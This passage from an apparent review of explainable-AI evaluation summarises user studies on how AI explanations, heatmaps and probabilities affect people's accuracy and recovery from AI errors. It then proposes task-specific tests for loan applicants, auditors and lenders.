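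This study also did not measure actual reliance. Participants rated how much they would rely on the reasoning, but never had to decide whether to accept an answer.

### Confidence, recovery and the kind of task

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used the same kind of visual puzzles as Wang and colleagues. In their first study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37 per cent to 50 per cent after they saw the AI's answer, and was 49 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

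The next study divided 100 people into five groups of 20. One group had no AI, and one saw only the AI's answer. The other three saw the answer with either a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the AI gave each option. The researchers chose ten puzzles for each group so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

People without the AI solved 25 per cent of the puzzles, and the groups with it solved 54 to 61 per cent. No group shown a heatmap or other addition did significantly better than the group shown only the AI's answer. People recovered from 37.5 per cent of the AI's errors when shown probabilities and 16.2 per cent when shown written explanations, but the differences between the groups weren't significant (p = 0.055). With 20 people per group and four wrong AI answers per person, the study was too small to show whether probabilities help.

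Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the format, because the written explanations and the probabilities came from different models, so the two groups may have faced different mistakes. People who can solve only a quarter of the puzzles alone will also often fail to find the right answer even if they suspect that the AI is wrong, so low recovery doesn't necessarily mean that they trusted it blindly.

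Written explanations did much better in a third study, in which 80 people answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who read a language model's explanations got 72.5 per cent right, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only its answers. They were the only group to beat the model, which got 60 per cent right, and they also had the highest error recovery, at 47.5 per cent. The paper reports significant differences between the groups in recovery, but it gives the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. Comparisons between pairs of groups separately support the gain in accuracy.

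In both studies, the format with the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust also had the highest accuracy and recovery. Wang and colleagues found the reverse. The highest-rated format can therefore be the best or the worst one, and a designer can't tell which from the ratings alone.

### When better decisions aren't the goal

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that a regulator who wants to know why someone was denied a loan may need something different from a manager using a model to make decisions. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* criticises researchers for testing explanations against criteria unrelated to any particular task. Requiring every chart to improve decisions with the AI would be a similar mistake, because some readers have no such decision to make.

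An applicant contesting a lender's refusal, for example, needs to know what counted against them, whether it is true, and what they could change. Researchers could test this by giving participants an applicant's records and a chart with one planted mistake, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else. They could then ask what the applicant should dispute and why.

Correct, justified answers are enough to show that an applicant can use the chart to challenge a score, provided the applicant can also say what would raise it. Evaluators should check that last answer by running the model. The chart also has to be faithful to the model, or the applicant may dispute the wrong thing. Satisfaction ratings can't replace these measures, because an applicant who is satisfied with a false reason has no cause to challenge it.

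An auditor has to find faults in the model itself, and researchers could test this without measuring reliance or trust. They could show auditors charts from several models, some with a known fault such as the 8-point penalty for women, then count how many faults the auditors find and how often the auditors report a fault in a sound model. They could also ask auditors to predict the scores of a man and a woman whose details are otherwise identical.

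The tests the lender needs depend on what it claims about a chart. If it claims only that officers can correctly explain a refusal to a customer, it can ask them for explanations and grade them. If it claims that the chart leads to better lending, it has to compare decisions made with and without the chart, including some where the model is wrong.
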